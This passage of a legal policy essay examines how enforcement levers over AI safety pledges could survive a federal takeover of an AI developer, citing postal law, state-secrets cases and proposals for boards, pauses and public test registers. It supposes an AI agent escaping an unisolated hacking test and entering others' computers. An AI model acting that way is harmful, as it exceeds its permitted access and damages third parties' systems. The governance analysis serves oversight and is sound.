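If Congress copied the Postal Service clause for a federal AI corporation, the FTC could sue the corporation for falsely claiming to isolate its tests. California still couldn't apply its own consumer-protection law, because the clause covers only federal statutes. The logistics firm in Ohio couldn't sue under the clause either, because private parties can't enforce section 5 of the FTC Act. Injury claims against the Postal Service also remain subject to the Federal Tort Claims Act, which excludes claims based on misrepresentation. The FTC appears never to have brought a deception case against the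 Postal Service, so the clause is untested for such cases.

The 2006 law also required the FTC to compare how the law treats the Postal Service and its private competitors. In its 2007 report, the FTC estimated that exemptions, such as those from state and local taxes, saved the Postal Service's competitive business between $39 million and $117 million a year, while special restrictions cost it between $330 million and $782 million. All five commissioners agreed that the business was at a net disadvantage, although two of them would have ended the report with that finding, according to an FTC press release (2008).

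Those figures measure costs, so they can't show whether legal exemptions make a public body careless. The method would still be useful for AI. Before transferring a developer, Congress could ask for a list of every safety duty the developer would no longer have to meet. Legislators would then be less likely to remove duties by accident, though they might still decide to remove them.

### What current proposals would and wouldn't restore

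Kalash's principle that a public shareholding should bring no immunity mostly preserves existing law. It would do more in a conservatorship, where Congress could leave out the housing statute's bar on court orders and its exemption from fines. Kalash also suggests that the state negotiate escrow arrangements for safety documents when it supports a developer with public money. A third party would then keep copies of test records that the state or the developer might later want to discard.

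*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a more drastic case, in which the US government runs a single project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this. Of her seven safety features, two concern foreign rivals and the verification of international agreements, and another limits the use of AI to speed up AI research. The other four, which cover reporting, pauses, a board and audits, come closest to replacing the lost levers.

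Under her plan, any technical employee could halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A board of civilian experts, with powers granted by Congress, would have to approve each major step by a supermajority, including starting a training run, using the model internally and giving it access to more systems. Before each vote, the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe. Staff who disagreed could take their case to an independent three-person panel, modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and could stay anonymous by sending someone else to argue for them.

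These features could prevent breaches that lawsuits only punish afterward. But according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the constitutional ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* applies to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, not just to FTC commissioners. A board that can stop a federal project almost certainly exercises such power, so the president could replace members who voted no.

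Congress can't avoid the problem by putting the board under its own control. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the head of GAO couldn't order budget cuts under a deficit-reduction law, because Congress could remove him and so couldn't give him executive power. The enforcers the president can't dismiss are therefore mostly state officials and injured people, who are outside the federal government and can bring their cases before judges with life tenure.

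To address the lack of information, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence, so agencies could no longer refuse to confirm that they had one. Laboratories would start by publishing voluntarily, with contracts and laws to follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record doesn't create accountability if nobody can act on it.

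### Four clauses for the isolation pledge

If Congress took over a developer and wanted the developer's pledge to isolate dangerous tests to stay enforceable, the statute would need a clause for each element of the lost lever.

| Element | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Who may act | A state attorney general, or anyone whose computers a federal AI model has entered without permission, may sue the responsible federal body in federal court. The United States waives its immunity from these suits. |
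| Ground | A federal body must disconnect test machines from all outside networks before a model attempts any hacking task. Breaking this rule, or misleading the public about compliance with it, violates this Act, even if staff were exercising policy judgment. |
| Information | The body must enter each test in a public register before the test begins, and each escape within three days. It may classify an entry's contents but not its existence. If it withholds a test's log from the court, the court must presume that it broke the rule. |
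| Sanction | The court may award damages, suspend testing, and impose punitive or coercive fines of up to $1 million per violation. The body must pay from its own operating budget. |

With these clauses, the firm in Ohio could recover its $2 million for the broken pledge as well as for the careless test, though each clause could still fail.

The first clause refers to a "federal body" because a clause that named only a new AI corporation would no longer apply if the government moved the tests to an intelligence unit. Near misses are harder to cover because federal courts require a concrete injury even when Congress has created a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly labeled 8,185 people as possible terrorists, but only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to other businesses could claim damages for the label. If an agent escaped and returned without touching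 anyone's property, there might be nobody who could sue.

Giving states a veto over tests would avoid the need for an injury, but it would probably be unconstitutional. In 1992 President Bush signed a related law that required a state official to agree before an agency could treat certain federal land as uncontaminated. In a statement published with notes on the White House's *Federal Facility Compliance Act* (1992), he objected that a veto would give federal executive power to someone not properly appointed to use it. He told agencies to treat a refusal as only the official's opinion.

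The second clause avoids the word "appropriate", which would let the government claim discretion, and refers to hacking tasks so staff can't avoid it by calling a test "training". The greater danger is a presidential exemption. Workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over illnesses they blamed on toxic waste burned in open pits. In 1995 Bill Clinton exempted the base from waste rules that would have required disclosing classified information, and presidents renewed it for years. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled against the workers because they couldn't pursue their claims without state secrets. An AI statute could require the president to publish each exemption and let it expire unless Congress approved an extension.

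The third clause tries to prevent the same result by making secrecy costly. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a surveillance law letting judges examine sensitive evidence in private hadn't displaced the state-secrets privilege. Congress would therefore have to name the privilege to displace it, and the executive branch might still argue that the Constitution protects it. The presumption is safer from that argument because the government could keep the log secret and pay the firm. The register is easier to defeat, since an agency could fill it with vague entries such as "evaluation, Tuesday" or leave some tests out. Criminal penalties for knowingly falsifying or omitting entries would help. Prosecutors have convicted federal employees, including civilian Army engineers, of environmental crimes. If the penalties were in state law, a president couldn't pardon the convictions.

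A fine on the AI body may only move public money. If a federal enforcer fines the body $10 million, the money returns to the Treasury, which funds the body. If a state collects the fine from the Treasury's central fund, federal taxpayers lose money but the AI body doesn't. The draft clause makes the body pay from its own budget, as postal law does, but Congress could replace the $10 million in the next year's budget.

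Suspending the tests would be harder to reverse. Suppose isolation adds a day to each test, and managers skip it for 20 tests to save 20 days. If they have a 50% chance of getting caught, a 30-day suspension delays them by only 15 days on average, so skipping isolation still saves time. The suspension has to last more than 40 days before skipping isolation loses time on average.

### The case against letting people sue

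The government would have serious objections to these clauses. Even if a public register revealed only the number of tests, a rival could use it to estimate how quickly the United States was developing cyber weapons. Lawyers would want to question the engineers whose time was most valuable, and attorneys general could sue to obstruct a president they opposed. A suspension could delay a defense that the country urgently needed.

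DOE and the Pentagon made similar arguments about hazardous waste, saying they couldn't fully comply because nobody had the technology to treat some of their radioactive waste. Congress gave agencies three years before they would owe fines for storing that waste illegally, and required DOE to produce treatment plans. An AI statute could likewise delay the register's publication or have a judge hear evidence in private.

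Judges also tend to defer to the military. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's sonar training to protect whales off California, but in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) the Supreme Court lifted the limits the Navy had challenged, accepting officers' judgment that the training was essential. Cases like this weaken the argument that lawsuits would stop urgent work, but they also suggest that judges might rarely use the power to suspend tests.

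The objections are stronger against a broad right to sue over any safety promise than against a narrow right to sue over isolation. A court can often decide whether a machine was connected to the internet without learning what the model could do or whom the government planned to use it against. Deciding whether a model was too dangerous to build would require far more secret information, and an internal board with full access would be better placed to do it.

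Congress would have little time for these distinctions if it wrote the takeover law during a crisis. The waste law took more than three years to pass after the House first approved a version by a huge margin, even though the country was not racing a foreign rival. A general statute passed in advance, covering any federal body that trains or tests advanced AI, would apply from the first day of a takeover, even if the president acted without a new law.
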